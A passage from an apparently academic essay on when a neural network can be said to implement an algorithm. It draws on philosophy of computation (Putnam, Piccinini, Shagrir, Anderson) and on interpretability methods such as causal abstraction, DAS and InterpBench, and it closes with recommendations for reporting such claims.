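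| Rival circuit as the pairs algorithm | Excluded | Ranked fairly high, below the circuit's own description | Excluded |
| Untrained 410M language model | Excluded in the one experiment | Ranked below the trained model | Probably excluded |
| Parasite features | Admitted | Ranked almost level with rotations | Unclear |
| Second symbol in the onion (genuine) | Excluded | Ranked high | Admitted |

Even if only linear maps are allowed, a rock can still count as implementing an algorithm because it has so many parts. Suppose someone records the positions of thousands of the rock's particles once a minute for seven minutes. Unless the seven records line up in a special way, any split of them into two groups can be made with some weighted sum of the positions and a single cut-off. Size probably also explains why rotations could steer large random networks on the pairs task. So wider untrained models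 may not be excluded, even though the untrained language model was.

The rival circuit does well on simplicity because its relabelling is short. The relabelling compares D1 with D2 and calls the result B2, and the interventions need a few short replacement rules. Linearity excludes the circuit because a linear map cannot make that comparison, and naturalness excludes it because nothing in the circuit checks the second pair by itself.

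Parasite features are the hardest case for a simplicity requirement. The maps that found them in Llama's addition consist of a rotation and only four more numbers. The map that makes a carry worth 7 has the same form as the sensible map, which makes it worth 10, so complexity gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

A naturalness requirement handles the extreme version of the problem. Sutter and colleagues imagine a copy of a language model with one extra neuron, which records the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Yet a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number makes gender appear to choose the verb. A rule that admits only what later weights read would exclude the extra neuron and keep the verb-number neuron. In a real model, though, other components may read gender to choose between "he" and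 "she". Both directions are then natural, and the rule does not settle whether their combination is.

The last column contains the fewest mistakes, but nobody has a procedure for producing it. Its verdicts on the rock and the rival circuit depend on knowing in advance how each example works, which is what researchers are trying to find out about trained language models.

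## Restricting by function and meaning

Some philosophers have looked for a further condition outside the system's internal states, in its function or in what its states represent, instead of restricting the map. A more recent account again restricts the map, by limiting how much information it may hide.

### Computing as a function

On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism (a set of parts organised to produce some result) and computing is one of its functions. Computing means transforming states, such as strings of voltages, by a rule that depends only on certain differences among them, so the same rule could run in silicon, neurons or wooden levers. A function is a stable contribution to an organism's goals, as when a heart aids survival by pumping blood or a calculator serves its owner's goals by adding.

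Rocks and planets have no functions in this sense, so they do not compute, even if a map fits them well. A stomach has a function, but digestion is not a computation because it depends on particular chemicals. Piccinini adds in *Does Every Physical System Compute?* that a process can contribute to someone's computational goals only if it is usable. Putnam's map fails this test too, because nobody can extend it without running the automaton separately.

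Shagrir objects that Piccinini does not explain in enough detail what the goals of a computing system are or how they pick out a computation. If the stomach had equilibrium points that did not depend on its chemistry and that helped keep the animal healthy, it would seem to have a function of the right kind, but Shagrir thinks we still would not call it a computer. A defender could accept that such a stomach computes, though this would weaken the case that the account matches ordinary judgements.

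His other example is closer to the problem with neural networks. Early vision finds the edges of objects, and on one theory it does so by computing a particular mathematical operation on the pattern of light. Piccinini holds that the function of this process is to compute that operation. Shagrir asks why its function is not simply to find edges, since finding edges is what helps the animal survive.

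### What training selects for

The mechanistic account does explain why a successful alignment on an untrained network means so little. An untrained network serves nobody's goals, so it does not have the function of performing the task. A trained network has that function because its users want correct answers and it provides them. But on binary items, a network that counts 1s serves this goal as well as one that checks each pair, so we cannot tell from the function which procedure the network uses.

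A network's training history is one possible source of the missing detail. Some philosophers define a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection preserved it, and gradient descent is a little like selection because it favours changes that reduce the network's errors. Piccinini rejects historical definitions for computation because he thinks that what a system computes depends on its present causal powers. Neural networks illustrate his reason. If someone typed in random numbers that happened to equal a trained network's weights, the copy would have the same activations on every input, and it would be odd to deny that it used the same algorithm.

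Even if history does count, it bears mainly on the outputs. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the change would affect the loss. The loss usually depends on the network's activations only through its outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if their activations differ. A network's design, its random starting weights and any penalty on large weights also influence which algorithm it learns. The starting weights alone made a difference in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks. These factors help explain how a network came to use an algorithm, but they do not mean that training selected for it.

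The same problem arises for a network's parts. If training had produced the neuron h1 in the hand-built network, one could say that h1 is there because it helps the network answer correctly. But one can't say that its function is to detect a mismatch in the first pair without knowing how the later layers use it, and that use is already part of the algorithm.

Training on binary items alone does not determine the task, because "are the pairs alike?" and "is the number of 1s even?" have the same answer for every binary item.

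The network that Sutter and colleagues trained to use And-Or-And is an exception. Its loss depended on interventions on an internal layer, so training did select for intermediate variables. A historical account of function therefore gives the correct result that this network is supposed to use And-Or-And, although flexible maps hardly distinguished that algorithm from its rival. Ordinary training includes no such interventions, so ordinary networks are in the position that *Computation in Context* describes for brains. Many computations can produce the same behaviour, and researchers have to narrow them down with evidence about the system's structure.

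### What the states represent

On semantic accounts, a system computes only if its states represent something. Rocks and walls do not compute on this view, because their states represent nothing. Rescorla, in *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*, finds the view implausible as a general theory, because a machine could manipulate meaningless strings of digits and we could still understand its computation completely. But he thinks representation is essential to explaining some computations, such as a computer's arithmetic and human perception.

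Shagrir and Sprevak use content for another purpose, to decide which computation a system performs. The argument starts from devices like the three-voltage gate. Shagrir gives it in four steps:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. We may classify it by one of these automata in one context and by another in a different context.
3. Something besides implementation must therefore determine which automaton counts.
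4. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

Suppose a sensor gives low, middle and high outputs. If low and middle outputs stand for apples and high ones for oranges, the relevant automaton groups low with middle. If we move the sensor to a place where middle outputs stand for oranges instead, the relevant automaton groups middle with high. The computation depends only on which outputs stand for the same thing and which stand for different things, so replacing apples and oranges with green and red would leave it unchanged.

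Piccinini accepts the first three steps but not the fourth. He argues in *Computation without Representation* that a computation is identified by its functional properties, not its content. If the sensor drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, that is a reason to group low with middle, whatever the outputs represent. Shagrir replies that the ambiguity can return. If middle outputs produce a small movement, someone has to decide whether a small movement counts as moving. He adds that function and content can conflict. The arm may stay still for middle outputs even though they stand for oranges, and an explanation of how the device sorts fruit would then have to follow the content.

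The philosopher Frances Egan replies differently in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* on The Brains Blog. She argues that a device behaves differently in two environments because it receives different voltages, and that this causal fact does not depend on what the voltages represent.

For a trained network, this dispute matters less than it might seem. Everyone can agree that the inputs to the pairs task stand for items and that the output stands for yes or no. These contents are the same whether the network counts 1s or checks pairs. Shagrir accepts that the content of inputs and outputs is sometimes insufficient, and that one must then consider the content of internal states. To do this for a network, researchers need a theory of what a hidden state represents, and the obvious candidates bring back the original problem:

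- If a state represents whatever it carries information about, a layer that keeps all inputs distinct represents every variable one could compute from them.
- If a state represents what training selected it to indicate, the content is no more specific than the function.
- If a state represents a variable because it varies with that variable and later layers use it accordingly, researchers have to establish this by intervention, as causal abstraction already requires.

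Shagrir favours pluralism about content and does not choose among theories of this kind. He also does not intend content to repair a permissive definition of implementation. He argues that implementation is a non-semantic relation and that content selects among the automata a system already implements. If the definition admits every algorithm that gives the right answers, content has to select among all of them.

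### Equal information

In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini summarise the robust mapping account they defend in their 2024 book. They keep the two conditions of the simple mapping account, but call a description that meets only these "weak". A "robust" description must also meet a condition called physical-computational equivalence, which requires the physical states to carry exactly as much information about the evolving computation as the computational states they map onto.

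Chalmers's input memory is an example of what the equivalence condition excludes. Suppose the machine with the states Even and Odd reads two digits. It goes through Even, Even, Odd if they are 0 and then 1, and through Even, Odd, Odd if they are 1 and then 0. Both runs end in Odd, but the list in the memory records which one occurred. When the digits are equally likely, the list carries one bit more about the run than the state Odd does, so labelling the list "Odd" violates equivalence. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book rejects a construction modelled on Chalmers's because it violates this condition.

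The same reasoning gives a verdict on several earlier examples:

| Physical state | Value it stands for | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Two copied bits, 0 and 1 | Exclusive-or is 1 | The first bit was 0 |
| The unit z, at 1 | Exclusive-or is 1 | Nothing |
| A low output from the three-voltage gate, read as exclusive-or | Output is 0 | Both inputs were 0 |
| h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 in the hand-built network | First pair differs | The first item was the 1 |

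The equivalence condition improves on limits to a decoder's size. Exclusive-or gives the same output for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the condition requires the network to merge these cases itself. A decoder that merges them fails the condition even if it has only two neurons.

Marcin Miłkowski, in The Brains Blog's *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, doubts that someone could evade the condition by gerrymandering which states count as irrelevant to the computation, because leaving states out could upset the balance of information. Danielle Williams objects on The Brains Blog that the robust mapping account and the mechanistic account are rival answers to the same question. Anderson and Piccinini reply that they are complementary: the robust mapping account determines whether a system bears the "signature" of a computation, and the mechanistic account determines whether performing that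 computation is the system's function. For a trained network, this suggests that function identifies the task and the signature identifies the algorithm.

Anderson and Piccinini also define "strong" descriptions, which require that an agent could use the system to compute. This rules out cases where the equipment that encodes the inputs or reads the outputs does some of the computing, as in Godfrey-Smith's pail of water. Kersten lists usability among the conditions for being a computing system, but Anderson and Piccinini state in their reply to Miłkowski that a robust description is enough. Requiring usability would do little to restrict the claims made in interpretability research. A decoder that reads B1 from a hidden layer is not involved when someone uses the network to get an answer, so the network can be usable even if the decoder, rather than the network, computes B1.

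### Applying equivalence to hidden states

The table gives a reason for caution, because the hand-built network fails the test at its first layer even though it was designed to use the pairs algorithm. It does better at the second layer, which has only four possible states on binary items, one for each combination of B1 and B2. The neuron g3 in that layer is 0 exactly when the first pair matches. But a neuron can carry the same information as a variable without the network using it in the same way. On the items 0, 1, 0, 1, changing g3 from 1 to 0 leaves the answer at yes, whereas changing B1 in the algorithm makes it no. Researchers would still need interventions to test whether the network uses its neurons as the algorithm uses its variables.

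Applying the condition to whole layers works less well in language models. If no two prompts share a hidden state, the layer always reveals the entire prompt, and no algorithm that discards part of its input could meet the condition. Researchers would have to apply it to part of a layer, such as the coordinates that DAS assigns to a variable. Geiger and Wu's group came close to doing this with BERT when they found that the apparent entailment variable revealed more than it should, because it also contained the identities of both words.

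However, someone can choose the part so that it passes. In the four-input example from the alignment proof, the map fails because the coordinate that stands for B1 also distinguishes input 1 from input 2, although the first pair matches in both. In the more economical version of the map, that coordinate carries exactly the information in B1, so the map passes. Miłkowski doubted that this kind of gerrymandering would work, but it works here because the relabelling can move all the excess information into a coordinate that the algorithm ignores.

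The economical map fails if only the network's actual neurons count as physical states. The hidden states for inputs 1 and 2 are (1, 1) and (0, 2), so both neurons have different values for the two inputs. For an electronic chip, physics and engineering practice determine which states count, such as voltages at particular places. For a network, the states could be single neurons, directions in activation space or arbitrary relabellings, and whether the equivalence condition holds depends on which are used.

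## Accepting trivial implementations and asking for more from explanations

Restricting the map by linearity, simplicity, function or information has not produced a procedure for finding the right algorithm in a trained network. Some writers instead accept that a system implements a great many computations, deny that this is a problem, and argue that the value of a computational claim lies elsewhere.

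### Rejecting the link between computation and minds

Schweizer sets out the triviality argument against the computational theory of mind as five premises that cannot all be true:

1. A bucket of water has no mind.
2. Implementing the right formal architecture is fundamental to the brain's having a mind.
3. The right architecture is some version of the language of thought, on which thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain.
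4. On the simple mapping account, the bucket implements this architecture too.
5. Anything that implements the architecture thereby has a mind.

Most defenders of the theory reject the fourth premise by tightening the definition of implementation. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and rejects the fifth premise. He argues that other sciences have nothing like it, since no tidy condition makes a mass of rock a tectonic plate or a collection of cells a brain. He thinks having a mind is a matter of degree across many capacities. He answers "Yes, and so what?" to the objection that the bucket still implements the language of thought, because the bucket shows none of the capacities that a theory of mind should explain.

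Schweizer places the constraints on particular explanations rather than on the definition of implementation. In an account of a vending machine, the inputs have to be real coins and the outputs real cans, and the mapping has to follow the causal chain inside the machine from coin to can. An account of the brain has to use the program's next state to predict the brain's next state, and the program's output to predict the person's behaviour on new inputs. Schweizer doesn't expect these demands to leave only one description.

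Schweizer is stricter than many neuroscientists about what counts as a computational account. Part of the brain's eye-movement system turns signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position, and researchers say it computes an integral. He objects that they have specified only the function, not the steps.

Rejecting the fifth premise does not affect claims about neural networks, since researchers who say that a network checks two pairs are not claiming that it has a mind. Schweizer's demands on explanations do apply to these claims, but a gerrymandered map of the kind in the alignment theorem can meet several of them, because it keeps the network's own inputs and outputs and gets the effect of every swap right. Schweizer relies on neuroscience to determine which features of the brain a map should respect, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about which features of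 a network a map should respect.

### Fixing the labels first

According to *Computation in Context*, a claim that a system implements a model is incomplete until someone specifies a labelling scheme, which groups the system's states and gives each group a value. The paper compares this with counting. As the logician Gottlob Frege noted, a pile of playing cards has no number until we decide what to count, since it may be fifty-two cards or one pack. We could get many other numbers by counting half-cards or thirds of cards. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the question "how many cards?" specifies what to count. Similarly, once we fix the labelling scheme, we can measure a circuit's voltages to find out whether it is an AND gate.

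The paper accepts that any prediction about a robot's path through an obstacle course is correct under some scheme. It replies that some schemes also predict correctly in a wider range of new situations, which is a reason to prefer them. It says the choice of scheme depends on the aims and background knowledge of each science, and offers no general rule for making it.

One of its examples is less convincing. It says that under Putnam's labels, if the rock is in state B now, we can predict that it will be in state A next. This works only for the minutes the labels already cover.

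The comparison with counting also doesn't fit how researchers usually look for algorithms. Someone counting a pile of cards chooses the unit before knowing the total. A researcher using DAS starts with an algorithm and searches for a map that produces it, which is more like asking whether there is some way to divide the pile into 37 things. There almost certainly is, so we learn very little about the pile. The researcher can make the claim informative by fitting the map on one set of inputs, freezing it, and testing it on others. The map is then fixed before the test, so the claim can turn out to be false.

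### Control in principle

Geiger, Harding and Icard go further than the other two replies, because they accept implementation under any map even though their definition already includes interventions. They start from the view that a causal explanation shows what would happen if things were different, and so how to control the outcome. The alignment theorem provides this in principle, and they even suggest reading its proof as a recipe for control.

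This kind of control requires a lot of prior knowledge. Someone with the table from the four-input example can control the network on those inputs, but only because the table's author had already worked out the algorithm's answers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think there is nothing more to demand if we want to explain only a fixed set of behaviours in one system at one time. But researchers almost never want only that, for three reasons:

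- They see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs.
- They want to know how it will behave after further training.
- A task such as summarising a text has no precise boundary, so no list of examples defines it.

On this view, a network may implement an algorithm that explains its behaviour badly, and a good explanation is one that helps us predict.

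### Whether prediction selects one algorithm

The hand-built network can be used to test this idea, because the answers of several candidate algorithms are easy to work out. Checking each pair and counting 1s give the same answers on all sixteen binary inputs, but other numbers separate them. Call the difference between the two items of a pair, ignoring its sign, the pair's gap. The network's output is then

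Y = max(0, |gap 1 − gap 2| − 0.99 × (gap 1 + gap 2))

The network answers yes when Y is 0. Algebra shows that Y is positive exactly when the larger gap is more than 199 times the smaller one. This gives a third candidate, which compares the sizes of the gaps without checking whether either pair matches.

| Items | Y | Network | Checks each pair | Counts 1s | Compares gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
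| 0, 2, 0, 5 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.05 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0, 200, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | Yes | No | No |

The second row rules out counting 1s. In the third row, neither pair matches, so the correct answer is yes, but the network outputs no. The pairs algorithm is therefore not an exact account of the network that Geiger, Harding and Icard designed to implement it. Comparing gaps predicts every answer.

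They discuss a similar case, a network that matches an algorithm on all but a few inputs. Strictly, it implements a different algorithm with the errors built in. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, partly because it lets us describe an error as the network misrepresenting a pair, not as part of the design. For the hand-built network, the gap rule is about as simple as the pairs algorithm, so simplicity does not settle the choice. If all the inputs of interest have gaps of similar size, both predict the same answers.

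If two algorithms compute the same function on every input, we cannot find out which one a network uses by predicting the unchanged network's outputs, even on new inputs. The rival circuit, which works out the final answer from all four items in one step, agrees with the pairs algorithm on every input if both can compare items of any kind. And-Or-And and And-Or also always agree.

Further training might distinguish a circuit that uses the pairs algorithm from a rival that has one table for all four items. Suppose each part of both circuits is a lookup table that training fills in row by row, and both circuits already handle 0s and 1s. Each then trains on four examples, which combine the first pair 0, 0 with each of the four possible pairs of up and down arrows. In the pairs circuit, these examples fill in every row for arrow pairs in the table for B2, so the circuit will also answer correctly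 when the arrows follow any other pair of 0s and 1s. The rival's table will still lack the twelve rows in which the arrows follow 0, 1 or 1, 0 or 1, 1.

Real networks are not lookup tables, so predictions of this kind need both an algorithm and a theory of how the network learns. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this. The experiment they describe to support their view tests predictions about new inputs, not about further training.

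### Predicting when a language model is right

A gerrymandered map can appear to predict a network's behavior well when the predictions come entirely from the algorithm. Suppose a network is accurate and someone aligns it with a correct algorithm through an arbitrary map. The claim that the network implements the algorithm predicts that it will give correct answers on new inputs. It mostly will, but we could have predicted this from its accuracy alone. A successful prediction supports the claim only if we could not have predicted as well without the map.

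Huang and colleagues included such a comparison in their experiment on predicting when a language model's answers are correct. Their tasks ranged from symbol manipulation to recalling facts and following instructions. They changed familiar inputs, sometimes in ways irrelevant to the task, such as using a different currency sign, and sometimes by altering the inputs themselves, such as using names from another language. The model was less accurate on the changed versions.

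Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's value v from a new input into runs on familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. It then averages the probability that these runs give to y, the model's answer to the new input:

P(y | v) = average of P(y | v, background) over the familiar inputs

Here, the background is the part of the hidden state that does not hold the variable. A high average means that the variable is enough to produce the answer whatever the background, so the method predicts that the answer is correct. A second method, value probing, uses the position of v relative to the boundaries between the variable's possible values.

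Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from hidden states, regardless of what those states cause. They measured how well each method ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better. On changed inputs, they did significantly better than the existing methods. The causal information was therefore most useful on unfamiliar inputs, as Geiger, Harding and Icard's view would lead us to expect.

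However, the method should miss some errors. Suppose a model misreads a price of 7 lira as 70 and cleanly records that the price is above the upper bound. Inserting this value into familiar runs will make them answer no, which matches the model's wrong answer, so the method will rate that answer as probably correct. The method detects when the model stops using the algorithm, but not when the algorithm receives a wrong value.

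The study also used only one algorithm per task, so it doesn't test whether prediction can help researchers choose between algorithms. Researchers could repeat the procedure with the variables of a rival algorithm, or with a much more flexible map, and compare the scores. This would be a stricter test than checking whether swaps still work on new inputs. Flexible maps on an untrained model failed that check when the names were new, but a parasite feature can pass it.

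### Networks built to run a known algorithm

To test whether a method recovers the right algorithm, researchers need networks whose algorithm they know. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know where each step of the program takes place. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method may succeed on them for that reason. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, is meant to be more realistic. Each network is trained so that interventions on certain parts have the effects that a known circuit requires, while interventions on the other parts leave the output unchanged.

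A method tested on such a network can miss the algorithm its builders installed or accept one they did not. Many tests check only for the first mistake. Huang and colleagues chose DAS because it had the highest accuracy on benchmarks for locating variables, but locating the right variables does not show that a method would reject the wrong ones. Methods that use reversible networks, for example, can find And-Or-And in the network trained to use it but do not clearly reject And-Or.

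The known algorithm may also be correct only for a certain range of inputs. A benchmark that included the hand-built network and inputs such as 0, 200, 0, 1 would penalise a method for reporting that the network compares gaps, even though that description is more accurate.

### Matching the network's intermediate steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a standard that does not rely on new inputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own over some distribution of inputs. Explanatory faithfulness rules out the counting procedure as an account of a network that checks pairs, even on binary items where the two always give the same answer.

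This definition rests on the idea that a network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the computations it learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "ur-explanation" and hold that there is only one. Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that a network can implement many algorithms, and they judge each explanation by what people need it for.

The standard is hard to apply to an algorithm without choosing a map. The pairs algorithm gives B1 = 0, but someone has to say which of the network's activations correspond to 0. In the hand-built network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both do, and the algorithm does not determine which one occurs. If the match has to be exact, even the algorithm the network was designed to implement fails, and only a description that keeps every activation can succeed. If the explanation may use a map to translate its values into activations, the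 alignment theorem applies again, since arbitrary maps can match the network's steps to those of any algorithm with the same answers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its user. They discuss Dmitry's Koan, the principle that we can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we must choose how to measure precision. An explanation used to guarantee that a critical system is safe may need to match the network more closely than one used to steer a model roughly. This dependence on use fits poorly with the idea of a single explanation to discover, though one could say that there is one complete account and many useful approximations to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so their standard is closer to a well-designed intervention test than the layer-by-layer definition alone suggests.

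### What a claim about an algorithm should include

The unqualified statement that a network implements an algorithm says little more than that the network gives the algorithm's answers, if any map is allowed. Researchers can still use the word "implements" informatively by saying which maps they allow and what would show that they are wrong. A paper that claims to have found an algorithm in a network should report:

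- **The map.** This means its type and size, the layer it reads, and how many coordinates it assigns to each variable. If the map came from a search, the paper should say how many algorithms, layers and settings the researchers tried.
- **The inputs.** The paper should separate the inputs used to fit the map from those used to test it. At least some test inputs should differ in a way that would defeat memorisation, such as new names, and the paper should say where the network and the algorithm disagree.
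- **Rival algorithms.** The same search should be run on the same network for other algorithms that give the same answers, and the paper should report those scores too. A high score for one algorithm means little if its rivals score as highly.
- **Controls.** These include the score on untrained networks, and the effect of ablating the part that supposedly holds the variable.
- **A prediction about the unmodified network.** It should concern inputs that played no part in the search, and the paper should compare it with a prediction that uses only the network's outputs or confidence. If the claim is about one of several algorithms that always give the same answers, the paper should instead predict the effect of an intervention or of further training.
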